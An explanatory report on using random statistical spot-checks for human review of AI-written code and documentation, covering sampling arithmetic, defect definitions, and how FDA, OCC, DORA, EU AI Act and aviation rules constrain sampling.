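# Statistical Spot-Checks for Human Review of AI-Generated Code and Documentation in Regulated Settings

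## What is a statistical spot-check, and what can it show?

In a statistical spot-check, reviewers read a random sample of items and draw a stated, limited conclusion about the rest. Factories, auditors and bank examiners have long used this method. Banks, drug makers and other regulated organisations have a new use for it, because AI systems write code and documents faster than their staff can read them.

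An item is the unit that reviewers sample and judge, such as one code change or one document. A batch is the defined set of items that the conclusion covers, such as every AI-written code change from March. A defect is a departure from a written requirement, and the defect rate is the share of items in the batch with at least one defect. The supervisor is the public authority that oversees the organisation, not a line manager, and may ask to see all this.

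A typical conclusion is "We drew 60 of the 1,000 changes at random and found no serious defect, so at 95% confidence fewer than 5% of the 1,000 have one." This is useful to tell a supervisor, but it is weaker than it sounds, since dozens of the changes could still have serious defects and the spot-check doesn't identify which ones.

### Why reading everything has become hard

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main codebase. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the median pull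 request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of the total. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such counts miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability. They also treat their estimates as an upper bound because the company did not cap spending on AI tools and had many new repositories. A bank with old systems and strict release rules may well see slower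 growth.

Still, by the end of the study, about a third of the pull requests had received no human review. The company could not have used its human reviews to give a supervisor any figure for the defect rate in that third unless it had chosen at random which changes a human read, and He and colleagues describe no such random selection.

### Every item, the important items, or a random sample

Auditors have long distinguished between testing every item, testing specific items, and testing a sample. These are the three selection methods listed in *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies.

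Reading every item removes the need to draw conclusions about unread ones. It suits a small batch with high stakes, and sampling is not an option where the law requires a full review. But a reviewer can still read a faulty item and miss the fault. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the companion standard on sampling, includes such failures by auditors in "nonsampling risk", which covers errors unrelated to the choice of items. An organisation that reads everything in a hurry can have more of this risk than one that reads 60 items properly.

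When short of time, most people read whatever looks important, which is a sensible way to look for problems. *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for its examiners of US national banks, recommends this "judgmental" selection for targeting known or probable risks. But it forbids examiners to extrapolate from the result, and one of its invented cases shows why. Examiners check a set of 100 loans for the wrong accounting status. They pick all four loans in the two riskiest categories and ten from each of two larger categories. Five of these 24 loans, or 21%, are wrong, including all four of the riskiest but only one of the other 20. The 21% reflects how the examiners chose the loans, so it can't be used as the error rate for all 100. The handbook allows them to report only that they sampled 24 loans and found five errors.

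The same thing happens with code. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a practitioner's blog post, claims that reviewers focus on big changes and familiar subsystems and miss defects in small configuration changes and generated database scripts. The post offers no data to support this, and a team that reads only the big changes could not collect it.

In a random draw, the reviewer's judgment plays no part in choosing the items. Every item has the same chance of selection, whatever its size, author or quality, so the items people read differ from the rest only by chance. The laws of probability let us calculate how often chance will make a sample of a given size misleading, and the number in the conclusion comes from that calculation. The OCC insists that an examiner who takes the statistically correct number of items but picks them by hand is using judgmental sampling.

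Audit practice is somewhat looser. The PCAOB also accepts "haphazard" selection, and it lets auditors project results from samples they evaluate by professional judgement. This may be enough for an auditor who has plenty of other evidence about the same accounts, but haphazard selection does not yield a confidence level because each item's chance of being selected is unknown.

An organisation can also combine full review with sampling. Under the same standard, auditors examine all the items for which no sampling risk is acceptable and sample from the rest. The numerical conclusion then applies only to the group they sampled from.

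### What 60 clean items show

Suppose a bank's AI tools produced 1,000 code changes last month and 50 of them, or 5%, contain a serious defect, but nobody at the bank knows this. Reviewers check 60 of the changes, chosen at random. Assume for now that they recognise every defect they see.

On average, the 60 will include three of the defective changes. The chance that they include none is 4.2%, so the chance that they include at least one is 95.8%. This is the sample's detection power at a defect rate of 5%. Detection power depends on the defect rate. If only ten of the 1,000 changes were defective, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them just 46% of the time.

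The reviewers found no defects in 60 items, so they can rule out a defect rate of 5% or higher at 95% confidence. A rate that high would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. The tolerable rate is the rate the bank set out to rule out, here 5%. The upper bound is the highest rate still compatible with the result, here just under 5%. The OCC handbook calls for 59 items for this purpose. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, gives a rule of thumb that leads to much the same figure. Under that rule, the number of clean checks needed before claiming that AI drafts need no review is about three divided by the acceptable error rate.

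No sample can reduce the upper bound on the defect rate to zero. A supervisor with zero tolerance for some defect can ask for a very low tolerable rate and a very large sample, but, as the OCC handbook notes, only testing the whole batch can rule out every rate above zero.

In a spot-check, "95% confidence" means that a bad batch has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that this batch has a 95% chance of being fine. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, the Bell Telephone Laboratories engineers who worked out the method, explained the difference in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). They separated the chance that a producer submits a bad batch from the chance that the inspector passes a bad batch once it arrives. Their plan limits only the inspector's chance of error, because they saw no safe way to assume anything about the producer.

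A clean sample means more when the organisation already has grounds to trust the process behind it. A poor AI tool might produce 1,000 batches of 1,000 items each, with a 5% defect rate in 900 batches and no defects in the other 100. If reviewers check 60 items from each batch, they will find no defects in about 38 of the bad batches and all 100 good ones. More than a quarter of the batches with clean samples are then bad, even though the procedure worked as designed. If a good tool produced only ten such bad batches in 1,000, fewer than one of them would have a clean sample on average.

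### Why the count matters more than the percentage

Sixty items are 6% of a batch of 1,000 and 0.06% of a batch of 100,000. Most people's instinct is that the second check must be almost worthless. Here is the arithmetic, with a true defect rate of 5% in every row:

| Batch | Items read | Share read | Chance of finding at least one defective item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 95.8% |
| 100,000 | 60 | 0.06% | 95.4% |
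| 200 | 10 | 5% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | over 99.99% |

Making the batch a hundred times larger lowers the chance of detecting a defect by less than half a percentage point. Each item drawn has a one-in-twenty chance of being defective, and the number of items left hardly changes that. In a small batch, each sound item reviewers remove slightly raises the share of defects among the rest, which is why the chance of detection is slightly higher in the top row. The OCC handbook omits batch size from its calculation but restricts the method to batches of about 100 items or more.

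The lower rows show the problem with a policy such as "we review 5% of everything". A team with 200 documents will miss a 5% defect rate more often than not, and a team with 10,000 will read several times as many documents as it needs to answer the same question. Such rules seem to be common. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) reports that teams labeling examples to train AI models mostly choose the size of their quality checks without justification or regard to statistical power, and that the checks tend to be small.

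The same defect rate can, however, cause more harm in a larger batch. "Fewer than 5%" allows at most 49 defective items in the batch of 1,000 and almost 5,000 in the batch of 100,000. Although the statistics are much the same for both, an organisation may reasonably want a lower tolerable rate for the larger batch, and hence a larger sample, because the defects could reach more customers or patients.

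### Repairing defects and judging the process

People review AI output both to find and fix defects and to learn how good the process behind it is. They often confuse these two purposes, but a sample serves the second much better than the first.

A small spot-check removes few defects. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 50 of them defective, a reviewer who checks a sample of 60 finds and fixes about three defective changes, leaving about 47. In the batch of 100,000, the same sample size again leads to about three fixes and leaves about 4,997 defective changes. A 5% random sample lets reviewers fix about 5% of the defects on average, and fewer if they overlook some. A manager who relies on a 5% spot-check to keep defects out of production will therefore still let about 95% of them through.

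The same 60 items are nearly as useful for judging the process in one batch as in the other. According to the tianpan.co post, the purpose of the sample is to judge the process, not to catch defects. In its example, reviewers find three defective changes in a sample of 50. Fixing those three is the wrong response, or at least a badly incomplete one. The post recommends that humans read the rest of the batch and audit the same workflow's recent output.

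A sample can lead to many repairs, but only if people act on what it finds. They can read the rest of the batch, or they can trace the defects to their cause. The OCC tells its examiners to look for the root cause of each exception and leaves it to the bank to establish how far the problem extends. If all three defects in a sample come from one faulty template, staff can search the whole batch for that template and may fix hundreds of items that were not in the sample.

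A team may also make the opposite mistake and treat the results of targeted review as a measure of quality. Suppose it spends a week on targeted review and repairs forty defects. A diligent team could find that many even in a decent tool's output, so you can't tell from the count whether the tool is decent or sloppy.

Strictly, the sample supports a conclusion only about the batch it came from, even when reviewers use it to judge "the process." The OCC handbook limits every result to the period that defines the batch, so anyone who applies March's result to April is predicting that nothing relevant has changed.

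### Where the method came from

Western Electric made the telephones and switching equipment for the Bell System, in such large quantities that inspecting every item was very expensive. In 1924 it passed a quality problem at its Hawthorne plant near Chicago to Bell Telephone Laboratories. There the physicist Walter Shewhart developed the control chart, which tracks a production line over time, and Dodge and Romig developed sampling plans for accepting or rejecting finished batches.

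Their 1929 paper opens with the question "How Much Inspection?" and answers it in terms of cost. The buyer sets an unsatisfactory defect rate and the risk he will tolerate of receiving a batch that bad. The producer then looks for the plan that meets these terms with the least inspection. In their worked example, batches contain 1,000 pieces, the buyer wants no more than a 10% chance of accepting a batch that is 5% defective, and the factory normally runs at 1%. Inspectors check 130 pieces and accept the batch if they find three or fewer defective ones. Otherwise they inspect the rest. They inspect about 164 pieces per batch on average, and more when the factory's work gets worse, which gives the producer a reason to fix the cause. According to the American Society for Quality's profile *Harold F. Dodge*, the two men published their sampling tables in 1940. The US armed forces adopted sampling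 inspection for wartime purchasing, and present-day industrial standards descend from that work.

Dodge and Romig assume that the pieces in a batch come from essentially the same manufacturing conditions, that each piece either meets the specified limits or does not, and that the sample is random. A telephone part checked with a gauge fits these conditions well. For AI-written work, random sampling is the easiest condition to meet, because a code repository already lists every change and a spreadsheet can pick from the list. The other two take more effort. One month's output may mix several models, instructions and kinds of task, and whether a paragraph in a safety document counts as defective depends on a written requirement and on a person who can apply it.

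## Where may humans check a sample, and where must they check everything?

Before drawing a sample, an organisation must find out whether the law lets it rely on one. Some rules require a particular person or department to approve every item before use. Sampling cannot satisfy such a rule, because using an unapproved item breaks it, however good the item is. Other rules require a result, such as adequate testing or effective oversight, and leave the method to the organisation. A few rules prescribe sampling.

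Many of these rules predate AI tools and do not mention them. In those cases, the same rule covers a procedure or code change whether a person or an AI wrote it, and that rule determines whether a spot-check is enough.

### What the FDA told Purolea

In October 2025 investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The company told them that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written procedures, drug product specifications (the limits that a product or ingredient has to meet), and master production or control records (the templates that staff copy for each lot they manufacture).

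In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the warning letter that followed on April 2, the FDA objected to the lack of review, not to the use of AI as such. It told Purolea that a company using AI to help create documents must review them to make sure they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules. It wrote that Purolea's failure to do so violated 21 CFR 211.22(c), a US federal regulation that requires a drug maker's quality control unit to approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect the identity, strength, quality and purity of the drug. The quality control unit is the person or department the company has put in charge of quality.

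Purolea had stopped making drugs by then. The FDA added that if the company starts again with the help of AI, an authorised human from the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This is broader than the regulation, and read literally it would cover a discarded draft or a chat answer. The FDA was writing about AI help with manufacturing compliance, so a company that clears everything its staff will act on is probably doing what the agency wants.

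The letter is a limited precedent. A warning letter gives the FDA's view of the law, not a court's, although the agency can follow it with a seizure or an injunction. Purolea also had problems besides its use of AI. Investigators saw insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The FDA does not identify a particular error in the AI-written documents or claim that one of them harmed a patient, but it did not need to, because the missing review was itself a violation.

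### Why a sample could not replace the approvals

The FDA's letter doesn't discuss sampling, which wasn't at issue. The obstacle to sampling is the word "all" in the regulation. Suppose a drug company has 400 AI-written procedures. Its quality unit draws 60 at random, reads them properly, finds no serious defects and approves those 60. The unit can then be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 400 have a serious defect. This is useful to know about the AI tool, but the other 340 procedures still lack the approval that the regulation requires.

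If the quality unit tried to get round this by signing all 400 documents on the strength of the clean sample, nobody would have reviewed 340 of them. The FDA told Purolea that a human must have "reviewed and cleared" the output, and a related provision, 21 CFR 211.100(a), requires the quality unit both to review and to approve written production procedures. The sample would also leave room for more than a dozen procedures with serious defects, and the quality unit would have signed those too.

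The FDA has no general objection to sampling. Purolea's other violations included failing to test samples of each ingredient, and 21 CFR 211.165 calls for statistical criteria when a company accepts or rejects its finished lots. The regulations also let a manufacturer rely on some of a supplier's test results if it confirms their reliability at suitable intervals, which Purolea had not done, but they include no such option for procedures.

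It makes sense to sample tablets but check every procedure. Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so a company that tested every tablet would have none left to sell, but reading a procedure does not damage it. A faulty tablet also reaches only one patient, while a wrong limit in a master record can affect every lot that staff make from it. In the telephone factory of Dodge and Romig's day, a procedure would have been closer to the die that stamps the parts than to one of the parts.

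### What a sample could still do at a drug company

Once the quality unit has approved all 400 procedures, the company can use a sample to test how good those approvals are. A reviewer who took no part in the approvals draws 60 of the procedures at random and checks each against the written requirements. If all 60 are sound, the company can claim that fewer than 5% of its approved procedures have a serious defect, provided that the reviewer recognises defects reliably. If three are defective, the quality unit has been approving defective procedures, and the company has reason to reopen its approvals.

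This result measures the AI tool and the approver together. Sixty sound procedures could mean that the approvers corrected many bad drafts, or that the drafts were good and the approvers barely looked at them. To find out which, a company can have approvers record each correction, or draw a separate sample of drafts before the quality unit sees them.

The regulations already contain something similar. Under 21 CFR 211.180(e), a manufacturer must review its quality standards for each drug at least once a year, including a representative number of lots and their records. The quality unit must still review the production records for every lot before release, which Purolea had also neglected to do. The manufacturer uses the yearly review to decide whether its standards or methods need to change, but that review can't replace the review of each lot.

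A random sample of any size would have missed one of Purolea's failures. The company distributed its drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably yields a product within specification. When the investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. A random sample is drawn from existing documents, so it can't reveal that a document is missing. To find the gap, someone has to go through the regulations and check which document covers each requirement. That person has to know the regulations from a source other than the AI tool.

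### The OCC's guide for bank examiners

Banks have more freedom. The most direct federal text on their use of generative AI is a guide for examiners, which imposes no duty on banks. The OCC introduced it in *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, November 4, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, so the guide applies to ordinary chatbots and coding tools as well as more powerful systems.

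The OCC's (2026) guide, which the agency calls a supervisory framework, starts from the principle that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Higher-consequence uses "may warrant" more direct human oversight, among other controls. The OCC uses this kind of wording instead of "must" throughout the framework.

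The OCC expressly disclaims any new supervisory expectations or enforceable standards in its AI framework and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Departing from the framework does not by itself give examiners grounds for a "matter requiring attention", the formal finding that obliges a bank to fix a problem. Such a finding now requires an actual violation of banking or banking-related law, or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk, according to another law firm's explanation, Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

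The framework sets no binding requirements, so a bank that spot-checks its AI output does not breach it, but the bank can still breach other laws. If an AI tool writes 1,000 letters to customers and five misstate a fee, the bank may have violated consumer protection law in those five. Finding no errors in a sample of 60 letters is no defence against a customer who received one of the five. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC identifies invented statements about fees, interest rates and account status as a source of legal liability and encourages banks to require verification in higher-impact situations.

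### Why code assistance is in both a high and a low tier

The framework includes four illustrative risk tiers, which Crowell & Moring set out with the OCC's examples. In shortened form they are:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own; hard to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Payment agents, real-time credit decisions |
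| 2, high | Acts directly or carries much weight in decisions; humans monitor it | AI-assisted underwriting, code assistance for "internal code or data access changes" |
| 3, moderate | Supports decisions; a human must approve; reversible; limited data sensitivity | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action; no exposure of customer or financial data; humans fully in control | Internal productivity tools, code assistance |

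Code assistance is in both Tier 2 and Tier 4 because the tiers classify uses, and the same coding tool can be used in many ways. An analyst may ask it to explain an error message or draft a throwaway script, which has no effect until the analyst acts on it. An engineer may use it to change which employees can open customer accounts. Crowell & Moring concludes that a bank should classify a tool by its permissions and its potential effect on live systems, whatever the vendor calls it.

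The boundary is still unclear. Almost all the code a bank's engineers write is "internal code", so on a broad reading nearly every change they make with AI belongs in Tier 2, and little more than explanations and scratch work remains in Tier 4. A narrower reading would limit Tier 2 to changes that affect live systems or access to data. The seven factors Steptoe lists behind the tiers help with particular cases: the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. Reversibility needs some care with code, because engineers can undo a faulty change in minutes but can't undo a payment that has left the bank or recall customer data that the change exposed.

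For a spot-check, the bank should sort the changes rather than the tools. If 30 of last month's 1,000 AI-written changes touch payments or access to customer data, a human could approve each of those 30 before release, and reviewers could draw a random sample from the other 970. The upper bound would then apply only to the 970. Auditors also combine full review with sampling in this way. The bank would use its own judgement to decide which changes need full review and which can be sampled.

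### How sampling can change the tier

A low tier alone doesn't justify checking only a sample, since a use is in that tier partly because a human approves or controls its output. For example, document summaries for credit memos are in Tier 3, whose profile includes mandatory "human-in-the-loop" control. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's account, describes this control as review and approval before anyone uses or executes the output.

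If staff read only 60 of 1,000 summaries, the other 940 go into credit memos without approval. The tool then no longer fits Tier 3 and looks more like Tier 2, where the human role is "human-on-the-loop", meaning that people actively monitor the tool and have the authority and practical ability to intervene. The bank may still have good reasons to sample, since a wrong summary is as easy to correct as before, but it can't justify the lower rating with a review it has stopped doing. The same applies to code assistance in Tier 4, where humans are supposed to be fully in control. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of the pull requests had no human review by the end, and a bank in that position would struggle to claim that humans fully control its coding tools.

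A random sample fits better as one part of human-on-the-loop control. Reviewers who read 60 random changes a week can notice that a tool has got worse. To meet the rest of the definition, they must also be able to act in time, such as by suspending the tool or rolling back its changes. If the sample reaches them a month after release, they can only document what has already happened.

Examiners may not look more favorably on a bank for reading every change. The OCC wants reviewers to have the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or stop an action, and an article in the National Law Review notes that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight. The OCC calls an empty review "a nominal click", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. The framework does not assign fixed controls to each tier, and Morrison Foerster lists operating volume among the factors that may determine how closely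 humans are involved. A bank could therefore argue that 60 careful readings, with automated tests on all 1,000 changes, are better evidence than 1,000 hurried approvals. The tiers don't guarantee that an examiner will agree, and the argument is much weaker for payments than for internal reports.

The case for sampling is weaker still when defects are rare but serious. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests that monitoring may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. A random sample measures average performance well but is likely to miss infrequent events. If one of the 1,000 changes would expose every customer's account, a sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it. A bank needs other protection, such as limits on what the tool can access and modify or a full review of every change in the dangerous category.

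The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and states in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Full review was the obvious choice for a single document that many examiners will use.

### The April model-risk guidance and New York's advice

Bank staff looking for a rule on AI often turn first to model-risk guidance, which addresses the harm that faulty quantitative models can cause. The three federal banking agencies replaced their long-standing version in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions as well as produce text) from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of such systems, and in November the OCC published its examiner framework, which covers them.

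The exclusion covers the AI that writes the code, but not necessarily what the code does. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. If a bank's AI tool writes a new credit-scoring model, the tool is out of scope, but the scoring model seems to meet the definition, just as it would if an employee had written it. The bank would then have the guidance's principles on testing and validation to consider for that model. A spot-check of the month's code changes would be a poor substitute for that testing and validation, since it might never select the files that contain the model. Ordinary software, such as a program that applies fixed rules without any such theory, is outside the definition regardless of who writes it.

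Even within its scope, the April guidance imposes few requirements. The agencies describe it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank for not complying with it. It therefore neither requires human review of every AI-written change nor endorses sampling.

According to Crowell & Moring, the May 2026 AI advisory from New York's Department of Financial Services lists extra testing, validation and human oversight as steps that a firm may take, as part of secure programming, before it puts AI-written code into production. This wording leaves the amount of oversight open, so a firm could review a sample. A bank that follows the advice would draw its sample from changes that are ready for release and hold them back until the reviewers finish, because a monthly sample of code that is already running would come too late.

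A bank can also limit its own freedom to sample. If it has told its examiners that a human approves every AI-written change, or assumed this in its risk assessment, that will no longer be true once it switches to spot-checks. Crowell & Moring warn that banks may need to substantiate the human oversight their assessments rely on. The bank should update its policy and risk assessment before it starts sampling.

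### EU rules for financial firms and high-risk AI

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), adopted in 2022, governs technology risk at banks, insurers and other financial firms. It treats individual changes more strictly than the US guidance does. Firms must have risk-based controls to ensure that they record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to their IT systems. Approval must therefore cover each change, as it does for a drug maker's procedures.

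The rules on reading the code are looser. Under DORA, a firm's testing programme should provide for source-code reviews "where feasible", among other tests. A 2024 supplementary regulation requires procedures for source-code reviews that cover static testing, which examines code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it. Software can do much of this work, and neither text requires a human to read every changed line.

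A bank under DORA could therefore run automated tests on every change, have a responsible person approve each one based on the results, and ask reviewers to read a random sample in depth. The sample would show whether the tests and approvals let defects through, but it could not justify releasing the unsampled changes without approval. The 2024 regulation also requires those who approve changes to be independent of those who request or make them, so an AI agent could not approve its own changes.

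Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or screen job applicants. It does not generally require a human to check every output, though people sometimes read it that way. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

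Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a check of every match when a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Because the article states this duty explicitly for biometric matches, its general wording probably does not impose the same duty on other systems. A general coding assistant is not usually a high-risk system, but a credit-scoring system that it helps to build may be. Article 14 would then govern how people oversee the scores, without requiring them to read each line of code. The EU amends its digital rules often, so a compliance team should check the consolidated texts before relying on any of this.

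### Medicines, medical devices and aircraft

European drug regulators have proposed adding an annex on AI, Annex 22, to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the counterpart of the FDA's manufacturing rules. Under the draft that the European Commission published for consultation in July 2025, generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In less critical applications, qualified staff would always be responsible for making sure that the output is suitable for its purpose.

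The draft links human review to testing for the simpler, more predictable AI models it allows in critical work. If a company has tested a model less thoroughly because a human makes the final decision, it may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is. Stronger evidence about the model can reduce the human checks. The draft does not extend this option to large language models in critical work, and the final wording may differ, so a manufacturer shouldn't base a sampling plan on it yet.

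Medical device makers face less strict rules for the software that runs their factories and quality systems. Under the FDA's guidance on *Computer Software Assurance*, finalised in September 2025, they should identify what could go wrong if a software function fails and match their testing to that risk. Functions whose failure could foreseeably endanger patients need more rigorous testing, while less risky ones may need only informal tests. The guidance does not set a share of code that humans must read. A manufacturer could include a spot-check in its evidence, but it would also have to show that the software works for its intended use, and reading 60 code changes does not show that. The guidance does not cover software inside the devices.

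Aviation has some of the strictest rules. DO-178C, a standard that aviation authorities accept as a way to show that airborne software is safe, grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it has no safety effect. For Levels A to C, developers must verify that the source code meets its detailed requirements and that each part traces to one of them. Checking only a random sample would leave the rest of the code unverified. At Level D, the standard doesn't require these source code checks and relies more on tests against the higher-level requirements.

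Under DO-178C, the developer verifies everything, but a human does not always have to read the code. An automated tool can do some of the checking, but the developer must first qualify it by producing evidence that it works reliably. Certification authorities examine samples of the developer's records to judge whether the reviews took place and were done well, much as a second reviewer could sample the approvals at a drug company.

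### Room for sampling in each setting

Where the table has "open", the organisation chooses the method and has to defend it, and its supervisor may disagree.

| Setting | Duty | Room for sampling |
|---|---|---|
| US drug makers: procedures and specifications | The quality unit approves or rejects all of them, and the FDA expects a human to review AI-written ones | None in place of approval; a sample can test completed approvals |
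| US drug makers: ingredients and finished lots | Test representative samples against specifications | Part of the rule |
| US national banks: generative and agentic AI | Existing law applies; the OCC framework adds no duty | Open, but less human review may raise the risk tier |
| US banks: quantitative models | The April 2026 guidance has no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI | Open |
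| Financial firms under New York's regulator | Advice that secure practice may include human oversight of AI-generated code before production | Open, if reviewers finish before release |
| EU financial firms under DORA | Test and approve all changes; have procedures for source-code review | None in place of approval; open for in-depth human reading |
| High-risk AI systems in the EU | Effective human oversight in proportion to risk | Open, except that two people must verify each remote biometric match, with some exceptions |
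| EU drug makers under draft Annex 22 | No large language models in critical work; qualified staff answer for output elsewhere | Uncertain until the text is final |
| Medical device makers: factory and quality software | Match testing to the risk of failure | Open, as one part of the evidence |
| Airborne software, Levels A to C | Verify all source code against its requirements | None for the developer; authorities sample the records |

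## What counts as one item and one defect, and how is the sample drawn?

Where the law allows sampling, the organisation has to decide what one item is, what makes an item defective, and how to pick the items that people will read. It should write these decisions down before anyone calculates a sample size, because "60 clean items" could mean 60 lines of code or 60 software releases.

### How the same output can have a 0.5% and an 18% defect rate

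Suppose an insurer's AI tool writes 1,000 reports, each with 40 factual claims, such as a fee, a date or a policy limit. One claim in 200 is false, so the defect rate per claim is 0.5%. If errors are independent, the probability that all 40 claims in a report are true is 0.995^40, or about 82%, so about 18% of reports contain at least one false claim. The insurer could truthfully give its supervisor a defect rate of 0.5% or about 18%, depending on whether it counts claims or reports.

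Errors with a common cause tend to occur in the same reports, which lowers the share of reports that are defective. If the 200 false claims came ten to a report, only 20 reports, or 2%, would be defective.

The choice of item misleads people most when the sample contains no defects. If reviewers check 60 random claims and all are true, the insurer can state at 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the claims are false. Most people would take "fewer than 5%" to refer to reports, but at a rate just under 5% per claim, about 87% of the reports could contain at least one false claim, again if errors are independent.

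Sampling individual claims doesn't save work either, if the reports are what matter. To rule out a 5% defect rate per report, the insurer would have to rule out a rate of about 0.13% per claim. That takes about 2,300 claims with no false ones, nearly as many as the 2,400 in sixty whole reports.

### Lines, functions, change requests and releases

A line of code is easy to count but hard to judge in isolation. Whether a line that compares a balance with a limit is correct depends on where the limit came from and what the code does next. If the AI tool left out a check of the user's permission, the defect isn't on any line, so a reviewer who samples lines can't find it.

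A function is a named block of code that does one task. Automated checkers handle functions well, and researchers often use a function as the item. But a function that is correct by itself can still do damage when another part of the program calls it at the wrong time.

A change request, such as a pull request, has a stated purpose, so a reviewer can compare the code with what someone asked for. Engineers also approve, reject and undo work one change request at a time. For these reasons it is the best choice of item for most spot-checks. But change requests vary in size, and a tool that starts to bundle more work into each one will have a higher defect rate per change even if its code is no worse. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If the number of defects per line stayed constant, that growth would make a median-sized pull request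 about 1.7 times as likely to contain a defect.

A release is what customers receive, but it is too big to be a useful item. If each release bundles 50 changes and 5% of changes are defective, about 92% of releases will contain a defect, so sampling releases would add little information. A team with 12 releases a year would also have too few to draw a sample of 60.

### Claims, sections and whole documents

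Reviewers can check a single factual claim against its source quickly, but they first have to agree on how to count claims. "The fee is $12 a month from 1 March" could be one claim or two. Counting claims, like counting lines of code, also misses anything the AI tool left out. For this reason, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of item in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, which tested AI-written notes of medical consultations. Their reviewers checked the sentences of each note to find invented statements, and the sentences of the consultation transcript to find omissions.

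For letters and procedures, the right item is usually the whole document, since that is what a customer receives or a quality unit approves. For a file of several hundred pages, a section may be the largest unit a reviewer can check properly. A reviewer who sees only one section will miss contradictions between sections, so someone has to look for those separately.

### Defining and grading defects

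A defect must breach a written requirement, so something a reviewer merely dislikes doesn't count. Without a requirement to apply, even experts reject work that has already passed review. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, four open-source maintainers judged code patches without knowing who wrote them. The patches included 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of these again. They worked without the projects' usual automated tests, which may explain some of the rejections, but the answer to "would you merge it?" also depends a lot on taste.

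An organisation might start from definitions like these and replace the examples with its own:

| Type of defect | Serious | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| Code: security flaw | Lets a user read another customer's data | Shows staff an internal error message with too much detail |
| Code: wrong logic | Charges the wrong fee | Sorts an internal list in the wrong order |
| Code: missing requirement | Leaves out a mandatory approval step | Leaves out a requested help text |
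| Document: false statement | Gives the wrong dose limit | Gives a department's old name |
| Document: omission | Leaves out a failed safety test | Leaves an abbreviation out of the glossary |
| Document: unsupported citation | Cites a source that does not support a claim on which a decision rests | Cites the right source but the wrong page |

A defect's grade should depend on the harm it could cause rather than its size, since one wrong digit can be the most dangerous error in a document. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

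Grading defects by severity can change the result a great deal. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined 356 draft notes from tools that listen to a consultation and write it up. The tools had invented something in 11.5% of the notes, but only 2.5% had an invention in the top two of five severity grades. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five AI models that answered orthodontic questions, found seven times as many hallucinations (invented content) as errors with clinical consequences. The models' hallucination rates differed by as much as 27 percentage points. Their rates of errors with clinical consequences differed by at most six points, too little to tell any two models apart, so a clinic that chose a model by the ungraded count might not have reduced the errors that affect patients.

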